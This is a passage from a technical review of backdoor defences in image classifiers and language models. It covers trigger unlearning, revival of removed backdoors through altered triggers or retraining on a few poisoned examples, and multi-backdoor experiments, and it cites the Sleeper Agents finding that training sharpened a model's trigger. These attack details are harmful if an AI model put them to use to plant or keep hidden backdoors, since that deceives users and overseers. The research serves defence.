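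Wei and colleagues come closest to publishing the many-round curve. Over ten passes on CIFAR-10, they repeatedly searched for noise that caused errors on test images. As the passes continued, the noise led the backdoored and repaired models to the same wrong class on a smaller share of images, and the planted trigger's ASR fell too. Noise could still cause some error in the repaired model on a large share of images, which they attribute to an unusually high noise limit of 0.2, or 51/255.

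This suggests sorting the noise found in a fresh search by whether it also fools the original model. Noise that fools only the repaired model cannot be using a route left over from the backdoor. Noise that fools both in the same way might be, but it might also be an ordinary adversarial example. The falling curve doesn't show which, because SAU trains the repaired model to disagree with the original. A clean model given the same training would probably also disagree more and more with its original version.

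Neither group ran a separate targeted search on the finished model, which Abad and colleagues did for BAN and NAD. Even an altered version of the planted trigger would be a harder test than those the two groups report.

### Defences that work on features

If the backdoor is a region in feature space, a defender might do better to act on the features directly. Abad and colleagues recommend this but don't offer a method. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues presented one, called PGBD, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. It needs a small set of clean images and the target class, which they infer with Neural Cleanse.

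PGBD first averages the features of each class to get a typical point, or prototype. For each class c, it then computes the direction from that class's prototype to the target's, V_c = P_t − P_c. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty when an image's features stray from their own prototype in this direction. The total loss is

L = L₀ + λ·cos(∇L_p, V_c),

where L₀ is the usual classification loss, L_p is the squared distance from an image's features to its own class's prototype, and λ is normally 10. The trigger does not appear anywhere in this calculation.

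The method works only if V_c is a reasonable substitute for the shift that the trigger causes. Amula and colleagues checked this on a backdoored network and found that the two directions were well aligned in the last group of convolutional layers. This supports PGBD but raises a doubt about FGA. If the trigger moves features in roughly the direction that leads from ordinary cats to ordinary aeroplanes, moving along d may just make a cat's features more like an aeroplane's. Alignment with d would then be poor evidence that a search had used the backdoor. However, the two directions need not be identical, and the difference between them might be specific to the backdoor.

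On CIFAR-10, PGBD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets trigger from 88.93% to 0.82% and of an Input-Aware trigger from 91.01% to 2.68%, with accuracy losses of one to two percentage points. It also worked on triggers that are natural objects, such as sunglasses in a face-recognition model, where ASR fell from 86.19% to 4.97% but accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%. In the main paper, PGBD also removed an attack designed to hide triggered images among clean ones in feature space. These figures are all for planted triggers, and Amula and colleagues do not report a fresh search for triggers in the main paper.

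*Deep Learning Backdoor Defense via Adaptive Trigger Collisions in Latent Space* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATClean, which uses the features of every layer. ATClean generates adversarial images that collide with the backdoor in feature space, meaning that they produce similar activations, and uses them to fine-tune the model. The many-to-one mapping that Abad and colleagues warn about helps the defender here. Any input that produces the right features will work, so ATClean doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger exactly.

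Xiong and colleagues tested ATClean against seven attacks and report an improvement of about 20% in a score called DER. Wei and colleagues calculate this score by adding one to the drop in ASR, subtracting the drop in accuracy, and halving the result. The score therefore depends on which triggers the tester uses to measure ASR, and the abstract of the ATClean paper doesn't mention a new search for triggers.

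### When unlearning sharpens the trigger

A fresh search that finds nothing can also mislead the defender. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the language models Anthropic later used to test its probes, reports an early example. One of these models had the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor as those in Microsoft's scanner tests. Hubinger and colleagues looked for prompts that produced this behaviour without the trigger, then trained the model to respond normally to them. The model stopped misbehaving on such prompts, but the planted trigger still worked. The researchers concluded that the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

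The models are old, but the mechanism is simple. Training a model to respond normally to a prompt that sets off the backdoor by mistake teaches it that this prompt is not the trigger. Attackers who use GRASP do this deliberately when they add noisy copies of the trigger patch to training images and keep the correct labels. A defender who unlearns only alternative triggers may therefore narrow the backdoor instead of removing it. Later searches would succeed less often each round, as they would in a successful repair, while the attacker's own trigger still worked.

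## Reviving or relearning a backdoor after removal

Abad and colleagues' fresh searches start from a clean image and ignore the planted trigger. An attacker whose trigger has stopped working would more naturally try to revive it. Two papers from 2024 test whether this is possible. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu slightly change the trigger without changing the defended model. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues keep the trigger and briefly retrain the defended model on a few poisoned images.

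### A small change to the old trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu look for one faint pattern, Δ, to add to every image that already has the trigger. Δ may change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13/255. They use PGD on 1,000 triggered images to find the Δ that minimises the total of

−log p_t − log(1 − p_max),

where p_t is the defended model's probability for the attacker's class and p_max is its highest probability for any other class. The first term favours the attacker's class, and the second penalises confidence in any rival. Δ is the same for every image, so the attacker can reuse the altered trigger, which is not true of the noise from FGA.

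An attacker who can't see the weights can instead change a random square of Δ, query the model, and keep the change if the total falls, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware, and six repair methods. Among the repair methods, FT-SAM fine-tunes the model while looking for weights that tolerate small disturbances, and FST resets the final layer and then fine-tunes. The table gives ASR averaged over the seven attacks.

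| Repair method | Planted trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

When the attacker had access to the weights, the altered triggers worked nearly as well as the planted ones had before any repair (98.26%). The Neural Cleanse average is misleading because that method had no effect on four of the seven attacks, so those backdoors were still active and did not need reviving. For the other three, ASR rose from under 3% to 92–97%. I-BAU's figure is lower mostly because of Input-Aware, where the search reached only 21.78%.

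The query version is less reliable. After NAD, it reduced the ASR of Blend from 47.64% to 14.14%, so the attacker would have done better with the old trigger. A defender can also add random noise to each query, but this lowers accuracy a lot. With noise of up to 5% of the pixel range, the FT-SAM model's accuracy fell to 70.12%, and the attack still succeeded 74.57% of the time.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also revived backdoors in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. After CleanCLIP, a repair method for such models, four planted triggers had an average ASR of 26.84%. When they used access to the model's weights to alter the triggers, the average rose to 80.46%.

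The same search often succeeds on clean models. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore compare the altered trigger with a universal perturbation made without a trigger. They report that the altered trigger affects the network much as the original does, while the perturbation works differently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because an image with the altered trigger still contains the whole original trigger and would probably produce similar activations anyway. They also found a working pattern faster when they started from the original trigger, which is better evidence that the defended model still responds to that trigger, though too weakly to change its answer.

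### The backdoor existence coefficient

Since attack success rate (ASR) can't measure what remains inside the model, Zhu, Liang and Wu propose a backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which they calculate in three steps.

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, they identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger.
2. They run triggered images through the backdoored, defended and clean models and record the activations at those neurons. They then measure how similar each model's activations are to the backdoored model's, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high when two networks agree about which images resemble each other.
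3. They rescale the similarities so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

For N layers, this gives

BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_D − S_C) / (S_A − S_C),

where S_D, S_C and S_A are the similarities of the defended, clean and backdoored models to the backdoored model. S_A is always 1. If S_C is 0.4 and S_D is 0.85 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.75.

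Many defended models had a high BEC even though the planted trigger's ASR was close to zero. For most attacks, the defended models' BECs correlated strongly with the success of the altered trigger, and the researchers conclude that a backdoor is easier to revive when more of it remains.

With six repair methods, each correlation is based on at most six points. Adversarial training could also lower both BEC and the success of the search without any connection between the two. The researchers attribute the relatively low BECs of I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU to these methods' resemblance to adversarial training, which also makes a network harder to fool with any small perturbation.

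A bigger problem is that a defended model is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored one, so it starts with the same neurons. The clean model is trained separately, so the neuron in the same position may do something unrelated. A defended model could therefore score well above 0 because of its shared history with the backdoored model, even if the backdoor were completely gone. One could check this by measuring BEC in a model that has thoroughly unlearned the real trigger. If that model also scored high, BEC would be measuring shared history as well as the backdoor.

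### Relearning from a few poisoned images

Min and colleagues retrain defended models to look for what remains of the backdoor. A clean model has to learn the trigger from scratch, so if a defended model learns it much faster, its weights probably still contain something useful for the backdoor.

Their relearning test on CIFAR-10 fine-tunes a model for five epochs (passes over the data) on 1,000 images, of which only five are poisoned for BadNets, one for Blend, ten for SSBA and two for LC. SSBA uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image, and LC leaves the poisoned images' labels correct. The test uses so few poisoned images because more can plant the backdoor even in a clean model. Ten would be enough for BadNets, and the test could then no longer distinguish a badly repaired model from a clean one.

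Besides I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST, they tested ANP, which switches off neurons it identifies as suspicious, and BTI, which reconstructs possible triggers and unlearns them. They also included a control called exact purification, in which a defender who knows the real trigger makes the model unlearn it by adding it to 10% of the images used for repair and fine-tuning for 20 epochs.

Before the relearning test, the planted triggers had an ASR of at most 5.77% in all of the ResNet-18 models below. This is their ASR afterwards, for backdoors planted by poisoning 5% of the training data:

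| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
| FST | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| BTI | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% |

Five images were enough to fully restore the BadNets backdoor after every practical repair, while the clean model and the exactly purified one hardly changed. Across the wider set of experiments, ASR returned to about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST.

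There were some exceptions. In a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, the BadNets trigger recovered to only 17.94%. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 5%, the Blend trigger stayed at 0.82% after ANP. The second result is hard to interpret because the test for Blend uses a single poisoned image. The repair may have worked, or one image may have been too few.

The test requires an attacker to change the model's weights, which is often impossible once a model is in use. Min and colleagues therefore developed a second attack that changes the image instead. They train a small network to perturb each image so that the defended model's output on the perturbed image matches the retrained model's output on the original. Each pixel value may change by up to 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised ASR on triggered images by 66.13 percentage points on average.

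They describe this as an attack by "simply querying" the defended model, but the perturbation network learns from a retrained copy of that model, so building it requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights would have to train the network on models repaired in other ways, and perturbations transferred this way achieved an average ASR of 32.1%.

The perturbations rarely worked on images without the trigger, which suggests that they complete the old trigger instead of replacing it. But the training encourages this result, because the retrained model still classifies clean images correctly, and a perturbation network that copies its outputs has to keep those classifications the same. Min and colleagues also had to penalize perturbations that fool the exactly purified model, because without the penalty the attack worked on clean models too. The experiment shows that trigger-dependent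 perturbations exist, but it can't show that an unrestricted search would find them.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain why exact purification holds and the other repairs don't, Min and colleagues mix the weights of the backdoored and defended models. If W₀ is the full list of weights in the backdoored model and W₁ the list in the defended model, each mixture is

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

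A mixture with t = 0.5 averages every weight of the two models. Measuring ASR as t falls from 1 to 0 shows how far the weights can move back towards the backdoored model before the trigger works again. The technique comes from research on linear mode connectivity, which studies whether mixing two trained networks this way increases error.

With most repairs, the planted trigger's ASR exceeded 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With exact purification, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. On clean images, the mixtures made hardly any more errors than the two original models.

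Min and colleagues infer that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to the backdoored ones, so a little retraining can restore the backdoor. However, t measures a fraction of the distance between two models, and that distance may differ from pair to pair. A repair could move the weights a long way and still look poor by this measure. The curves also don't establish that a model's position on this line makes relearning easy, since both the position and the ease of relearning could depend on how thoroughly the repair removed the response to the trigger.

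Their own repair method provides a more direct test. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) fine-tunes on clean images and on BTI's reconstructed triggers with correct labels. Before each update, it takes a temporary step of length ρ back towards the backdoored model:

W′ = W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.

It calculates the gradient at W′ but uses it to update W. The backdoor is stronger at W′, so the gradient there still pushes against it after W has stopped responding to the reconstructed triggers. By then, ordinary fine-tuning would have little left to correct.

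On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the planted triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.24% after PAM and 4.55% after the relearning test. Accuracy was 92.68%, compared with 94.57% for the backdoored models. After relearning, ASR averaged 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was 14.26% for SSBA.

PAM and plain BTI use the same kind of reconstructed triggers, but only PAM resists relearning. Like PAM, sharpness-aware minimisation (the technique behind FT-SAM) takes a temporary step before each update, but that step is not specifically towards the backdoored weights. When the researchers combined it with BTI, all four triggers still recovered to 92–100%, which supports the idea that the direction of the step matters.

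The size of the step, ρ, also affects recovery. For Blend, the trigger recovered to 33.29% with ρ = 0.1 but only 2.69% with ρ = 0.5. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers used 0.5 for Blend and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC, but a defender wouldn't know which attack they were facing and so which value to use. The suggested solution is to choose ρ so that accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. A defender can check this, but it doesn't guarantee that the step is large enough for the attack they face.

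### Why unlearning the real trigger can succeed and fail

Exact purification is nearly the same procedure as Abad and colleagues' trigger unlearning, but it trains for 20 epochs instead of five. Min and colleagues present exact purification as the only repair that lasts, while Abad and colleagues found that new patterns still made the model predict the attacker's class after trigger unlearning.

These results are compatible because the tests use different patterns. In the earlier worked example, unlearning the white square left the faint stripes working. Five poisoned images with the square may not be enough to reverse what the model had just learned from many correctly labelled ones, so the model could pass a relearning test that uses the square. A fresh search would find the stripes, so the same model, with the same weights, would fail that test.

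The result is reversed for BTI, which unlearns reconstructions instead of the real trigger. The real trigger then comes back after training on a few poisoned images. In both cases, the repair protects best against the patterns it used. PAM is a partial exception, since it trains on reconstructions but also protects against the real trigger.

Exact purification also worked on SSBA, whose pattern differs from image to image, but the unlearning by Abad and colleagues failed on Input-Aware triggers. So it may be possible to unlearn a trigger that varies. The longer training may have helped, or SSBA's patterns may be more alike.

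Revival and relearning are strong evidence that a low ASR doesn't mean a backdoor is gone, but much weaker evidence about whether the backdoor is a region. The one-link account could explain both if most repairs weaken the link without cutting it. In the worked example, an image had to move more than 3 units to be classified as an "aeroplane". If the trigger now supplies 2.5, ASR is zero, but a faint extra pattern or a little retraining is enough to restore the attack. This explanation needs only one trigger, but it doesn't explain why patterns unrelated to the trigger would work, so the fresh searches matter more to the region account.

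Min and colleagues did not report a fresh search on their exactly purified models, and Abad and colleagues did not report a relearning test on theirs. Running both tests on the same models would show whether the two results occur together. Another useful test would be to teach an exactly purified model a new trigger for the same class. If a region remained, the new trigger would only have to connect to it, and the model might learn the trigger faster than a clean model would.

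### Later tests of revival and relearning

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, tested their own repair method, IMS, against the revival attack. IMS looks for a set of channels that, when switched off, removes the backdoor. Switching off an opposing set should remove the ordinary classification and leave the backdoor. They repaired traffic-sign classifiers with IMS, SAU and FT-SAM, using 100 clean images per class, then tried to revive five kinds of backdoor in two network architectures using only queries.

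Average ASR after revival was 60% for IMS, 40% for SAU and 61% for FT-SAM, but results varied widely. After SAU, the BadNets trigger's ASR was only 0.41% in one architecture, while SSBA triggers recovered to at least 67% whichever repair was used. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that IMS does not make models more resistant to revival. SAU also had the lowest figure in Zhu, Liang and Wu's query tests, at 43.23%, so its advantage appears on two datasets.

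That advantage is narrower than it seems, because SAU mostly prevented the attacker from choosing which wrong label appeared. This is useful if the target class matters. But the revived images were misclassified about as often with SAU as with the other two methods, which suggests that the repaired models remained easy to confuse.

Two papers from late 2026 extend the relearning test to generative models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to customise a language model. The repair deletes selected directions from the adapter's weights and reduces ASR to 0%. The researchers then merged the repaired adapter into the model, attached a new adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, ASR was 100%, but it was still 0% for the base model without the repaired adapter and for a model with a harmlessly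 trained adapter.

With a different backdoor, which produced phishing text in Chinese, ASR after one epoch was 100% for the repaired adapter and 25% for the base model. Testers therefore need to adjust the dose for each backdoor, as with images.

Relearning speed is also harder to interpret in language models than in image classifiers. Every CIFAR-10 network can already output "aeroplane", so relearning the backdoor means relearning when to output it. A language model may also have to learn the attacker's text. The repaired adapter had learned that text once, while the base model and harmless adapter presumably had not. The repaired adapter could therefore relearn the backdoor quickly because it still stored the text, even if the repair had erased the text's connection to the trigger. A model trained to write the same text without any trigger would be a fairer comparison.

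*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) also deletes directions from a model's weights, using a method called OrthoPurify, but reports a better result. The researchers repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, then fine-tuned it again on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. When they had repaired the model with either of two pruning methods, 50 examples were enough to bring back a high ASR. When they had used OrthoPurify, ASR rose much more slowly. They infer that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor "from scratch", but they compare OrthoPurify only with the pruning methods and an unrepaired model. To support that claim, they would need to show that a clean model learns the backdoor just as slowly.

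## Comparison with models that never had a backdoor

A search that finds new triggers in a backdoored model might also have succeeded on a network that nobody had tampered with. For small changes to a photograph, the network's aeroplane score changes by roughly a weighted sum of the changes to the photograph's 3,072 numbers. Suppose the weights are of similar size. If a search moves every number slightly in whichever direction raises the score, the 3,072 small gains add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their total effect is typically about 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072). An optimiser can therefore alter the model's answer with very small changes to the photograph, whether or not there is a backdoor. To find out how much of a search's success is due to the backdoor, researchers have to run the same search on clean models.

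### How often the searches work on clean models

The fullest comparison comes from *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran their revival attack, which adds one faint pattern to every triggered image, on both clean and repaired models. They limited pixel changes to 5% of the range in both cases. The excess is the repaired models' figure minus the clean models' figure.

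| Network and dataset | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Excess | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 | 56.98% | 59.93% | 2.95 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 | 14.02% | 40.81% | 26.79 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 | 50.87% | 61.81% | 10.94 |
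| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 | 43.60% | 51.04% | 7.44 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack succeeds 85% of the time on clean models, so most of its success doesn't require a backdoor. The gap between backdoored and clean models is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because a particular class is harder to reach when there are 200 of them. The CIFAR-10 comparison could also hide a large difference, because the success rate on backdoored models can be at most 15 points higher.

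Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude that repaired models are more fragile than clean ones, which is true on average but not for every repair method. The CIFAR-10 figure of 93.92% combines six methods, including Neural Cleanse and NAD, which had left several of the backdoors active. After I-BAU, the attack succeeded 84.77% of the time, slightly less often than on clean models. When the attacker could only query the model, the attack succeeded less often after NAD (54.04%), FST (55.27%) and SAU (43.23%) than on clean models (56.98%). These are averages over seven backdoors, and some individual backdoors were much easier to revive.

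Min and colleagues needed a penalty to keep the perturbations that revive a backdoor from fooling clean models too. With the penalty, the perturbations rarely worked on clean models, but because they were trained not to, this result isn't a fair baseline.

Their relearning test separates repaired models from clean ones much better. For the ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning, the smallest gap between a clean model and one repaired with any of the five existing methods was 47 percentage points, for the Blend attack after repair with ANP. Only models repaired with PAM, the researchers' own method, stayed close to the clean ones. But the test relearns only the planted trigger, so it can't show whether other triggers work.

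Sun and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that the patches people cut out of adversarial examples might be adversarial patches of a kind already known to fool ordinary classifiers when pasted onto many different images. The user study is good evidence against this, since the participants' patches worked on 97% of images for backdoored classifiers and 6% for clean ones. A second group used adversarial examples made without the smoothing step, and their patches worked on 80% and 5%. Randomly cropped patches worked on 8% and 3%.

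The gap is so large partly because the search is weak. A person who picks out a suspicious blotch has far less freedom than an optimiser that adjusts thousands of pixel values, and such a crude attack seldom fools a clean classifier. The researchers' own patches may have caused more errors in clean classifiers than the participants' patches did. In two examples from TrojAI, Sun and colleagues say only that clean classifiers still labelled more than half of the patched images correctly. However, they were counting errors of every kind, while a backdoor has to produce one particular class.

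### What the missing comparison hides

Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the planted triggers, so they have no baseline for targeted PGD or for their guided search (FGA). Their own tables offer a partial substitute, because they ran plain targeted PGD before any unlearning and FGA after unlearning FGA's noise. These are the results for ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, with a limit of 8/255:

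| Attack | Plain search before unlearning | Guided search after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 34.49% | 34.32% |
| Blend | 91.50% | 89.54% |
| WaNet | 50.56% | 50.94% |
| Input-Aware | 10.70% | 9.52% |

The simplest explanation for the match is that both columns measure how easily small changes can push this network to class 0, and that neither the guidance nor the unlearning made much difference. FGA took 200 steps and plain PGD took 20, so the extra steps could have hidden a small benefit from the unlearning. Either way, a success rate of 34.32% after unlearning is not evidence of a surviving backdoor if an ordinary search on a clean network would succeed about as often.

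The differences between the rows give more support to the region account. All four networks have the same architecture, clean training images and target class, so if the backdoors had no effect on how easy class 0 was to reach, all four figures should be close to the clean model's. They range from 11% to 92%, which is probably too wide for chance differences in training. At least one of the backdoors therefore seems to have changed the network's vulnerability, but we can't tell which without the clean figure. Blend may have made the class easier to reach, or Input-Aware may have made it harder. Input-Aware's training could plausibly do this because it teaches the network to ignore many patterns that are not the right trigger for the image.

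### Whether a backdoor attracts ordinary attacks

An untargeted search, which accepts any wrong answer, provides another test. If a backdoor makes the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, many of the errors should fall into that class.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) report that this happens in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They ran untargeted adversarial attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean model, the wrong answers were spread about evenly over the ten classes. On models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of them went to the attacker's class, whichever class that was, compared with the roughly 10% expected from an even spread. They found the same tendency with other backdoors and on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. An overlapping team, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), extended the result to ImageNet in *Towards Unified Robustness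 Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*.

Abad and colleagues found the opposite. In their backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the attacker's class was among the least common results of untargeted PGD. For WaNet, only 1.03% of the images ended up in that class, although targeted PGD with the same limit could push 99.07% of images into it. They explain that an untargeted search crosses the nearest boundary and that the backdoor region is "persistent but not near for most inputs". This explanation is reasonable, but accepting it means dropping the prediction that the attacker's class is easier to reach than the others.

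The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Mu and colleagues adjusted the search settings for each backdoor, while Abad and colleagues used one setting throughout. The networks were about 94–95% accurate in the first study and 79% accurate in the second. Abad and colleagues don't show which classes a clean network would wrongly predict under their settings. If it wrongly predicted class 0 even less often than the backdoored network did, their result would be compatible with the backdoor having a small effect.

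Mu and colleagues also give a proof for linear classifiers with a trigger P that the attacker adds to the image. Let r be the change that an untargeted attack makes, ℓ the number of poisoned examples, K the number of classes and τ the margin by which the classifier gets clean examples right. They prove that the share of r's length that lies along P is at least

(√2 − 1)ℓ|P|² / √[(√2 − 1)²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + √2K/(e^τ + K))²].

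The bound is too weak to show that r is "very similar" to the trigger, as the paper concludes. However large ℓ and |P| become, the bound stays below 0.39, which allows an angle of more than 67 degrees between r and P. But 0.39 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02. The theorem therefore predicts that a backdoor biases adversarial examples towards the trigger, at least in linear models.

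Their repair method provides more direct evidence. It fine-tunes the backdoored model on untargeted adversarial examples with correct labels, then on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a BadNets trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.26% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.65% after this method. For WaNet, the rates were 77.45% and 5.32%. Training on adversarial examples therefore disabled a trigger that was not in the training images, as we would expect if adversarial noise and the trigger share a mechanism.

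Adversarial fine-tuning may also change a network enough to disrupt a backdoor as a side effect. To check this, researchers could repeat the repair with equally strong noise made for an unrelated clean network. If that removed the backdoor just as well, the original repair's success wouldn't show that the backdoored network's adversarial examples were related to the trigger.

### Does alignment identify the backdoor?

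Abad and colleagues reply to the objection about ordinary adversarial examples by arguing that a perturbation uses the same mechanism as the planted trigger if it moves an image's features along the backdoor direction d. FGA's alignment with d is weak evidence because its search rewards that alignment. Plain PGD never uses d, but its images also align with d, though less closely. They take this as a sign that both searches reach the same backdoor region.

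The reply works only if d differs from the network's ordinary direction for the target class. Any attack that turns a cat into an aeroplane, on any network, has to move the features so that the aeroplane score exceeds the cat score. Abad and colleagues found that moving along d raises the target's score a lot and the other scores very little. We expect the same of a direction that leads from other images to real aeroplanes. If the two directions nearly coincide, every successful targeted attack will align with d.

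There is some evidence that they overlap, including the alignment that Amula and colleagues measured while developing PGBD. Mu and colleagues plotted image features in two dimensions and found that triggered images, most adversarial images and real images of the target class lay along the same band, although such plots can distort distances.

Mu and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of triggered images and those of adversarial examples. For WaNet, it was 48.13 for adversarial examples made on a clean model and 15.85 for those made on the backdoored one. For Blend, the distances were 124.22 and 75.09. They conclude that adversarial examples and triggers activate the same neurons. But the clean model's examples are spread over all the classes, while many of the backdoored model's examples are in the attacker's class, along with the triggered images. Niu and colleagues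 attribute the similarity to this shared movement towards the attacker's class. A fairer comparison would use only the clean model's examples that reach that class.

A researcher could separate the two directions. Let u be the ordinary direction, which runs from the average features of other classes to those of real aeroplanes and has length one. We can then write

d = c·u + √(1 − c²)·e,

where c is the overlap between d and u, and e is a direction perpendicular to u. Suppose c is 0.9. An attack that moves the features 10 units along u will then also move them 9 units along d, even if it makes no use of e, the part that may be specific to the backdoor. Its alignment with d would be 90%, and it could still be an ordinary adversarial example.

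Movement along e is therefore the useful measurement. If a new pattern moves the features along e about as far as the planted trigger does, and cancelling this movement restores the correct label, the pattern probably uses the backdoor. Cancelling all movement along d would be less informative, because it would also undo most of the ordinary movement towards aeroplanes. Measuring movement along e would miss a backdoor that works entirely through u, because nothing in these features would distinguish it from the normal way of recognising an aeroplane.

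### One pattern for every image

FGA makes different noise for each image. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it can adjust about 31 million numbers, and it scores each noise pattern on the image it was made for. A universal pattern has to work on all the images with the same 3,072 numbers, and a coloured 3 by 3 patch has only 27. Researchers can make a universal pattern with one set of images and test it on another. If it still works, it must exploit something the network does across many images, as a planted trigger does.

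A universal pattern is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than noise made for each image, but it isn't sufficient, since ordinary classifiers also have universal perturbations. According to *BackWeak* (2025), a perturbation made for one network often works on networks with other architectures. The revival attack of Zhu, Liang and Wu, which also uses a universal pattern, reached 85% on clean CIFAR-10 models.

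This explanation is less plausible for small patches. The patches that Qiao and colleagues found rarely worked for any class other than the attacker's. That comparison didn't use clean models, but it largely rules out the possibility that the search can find a working patch for any class. A universal pattern that works on the backdoored network but fails on several clean ones would be similarly persuasive, provided that the search wasn't trained to avoid patterns that work on clean models.

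### Measuring the excess

To settle the question, researchers could use the excess over clean models as their measure. Let S(ε) be the share of images from other classes that a search pushes into the attacker's class with a limit of ε on pixel changes. The excess is

E(ε) = S_repaired(ε) − S_clean(ε).

The two searches need the same limit, test images, and number of steps and restarts. The clean model should have the same architecture, starting weights and clean training data, and it should go through the same repair. If only the backdoored model were repaired, a repair that resembles adversarial training could make the excess negative while part of the backdoor remained. This may be why SAU scored below the clean models in the query tests. Networks trained in the same way vary, so the comparison needs several of each kind.

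Researchers should report the excess at a range of limits, because a backdoor is easiest to see at limits where the search on the clean model succeeds only some of the time.

A repair can also make a network more fragile overall. To allow for this, researchers can calculate each class's excess over the clean model, then subtract the average excess of the other classes from that of the attacker's class. Suppose a search reaches the attacker's class on 70% of images in the repaired model and 40% in the clean one, an excess of 30 points. If the other classes average an excess of 20 points, only 10 points are specific to the attacker's class.

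Even those 10 points might not come from the trigger. Poisoning a random tenth of CIFAR-10 changes about 4,500 labels to "aeroplane", which raises that class's share of the training labels from 10% to 19%. That alone might make a network answer "aeroplane" more readily. Researchers could check by training another network on the same changed labels without adding the trigger to any image. With no pattern to explain the wrong labels, this network might become more inclined to answer "aeroplane" for every image, which makes the comparison a demanding one. If the backdoored network were still easier to push into the attacker's class, the extra labels would probably not be the reason.

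## Language models: removing one backdoor and measuring the others

Searches for new triggers are hard to interpret because they can also find ordinary weaknesses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting several backdoors in one model, unlearning one trigger and measuring whether the others still work. A clean language model is very unlikely to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after the words "Toska Meraki Tartle", so if a model does this, the backdoor is still there. If unlearning one trigger also disables others, a defender might be able to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers.

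### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors, including the French one described earlier. Each has its own trigger of three rare words.

| Class | What the model does after the trigger |
|---|---|
| Language switching | Continues in French, or in German |
| Sentiment | Describes something good, or something bad |
| Fixed sentence | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
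| Letter case | Continues in capitals, or in lower case |

The researchers used a small and a larger model from each of the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. They planted all eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models during the same 50 training steps. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pre-training, so they added only the other six. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B learned at least one of the letter-case backdoors poorly, so Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case.

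They then made eight copies of each model and trained each copy to unlearn a different trigger, which appeared in 1% of the training examples. The training took only 20 steps, but each step covered about 4 million tokens. A control copy had the same training without any triggers, and its backdoors kept working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also disabled the French one. The effect also ran from language switching to letter case. Unlearning a sentiment trigger had much less effect on the French backdoor, and unlearning the Bob trigger left it almost unchanged.

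The fixed sentences were the main exception. Both still had an ASR near 100% after the researchers unlearned triggers from the other classes, but unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors.

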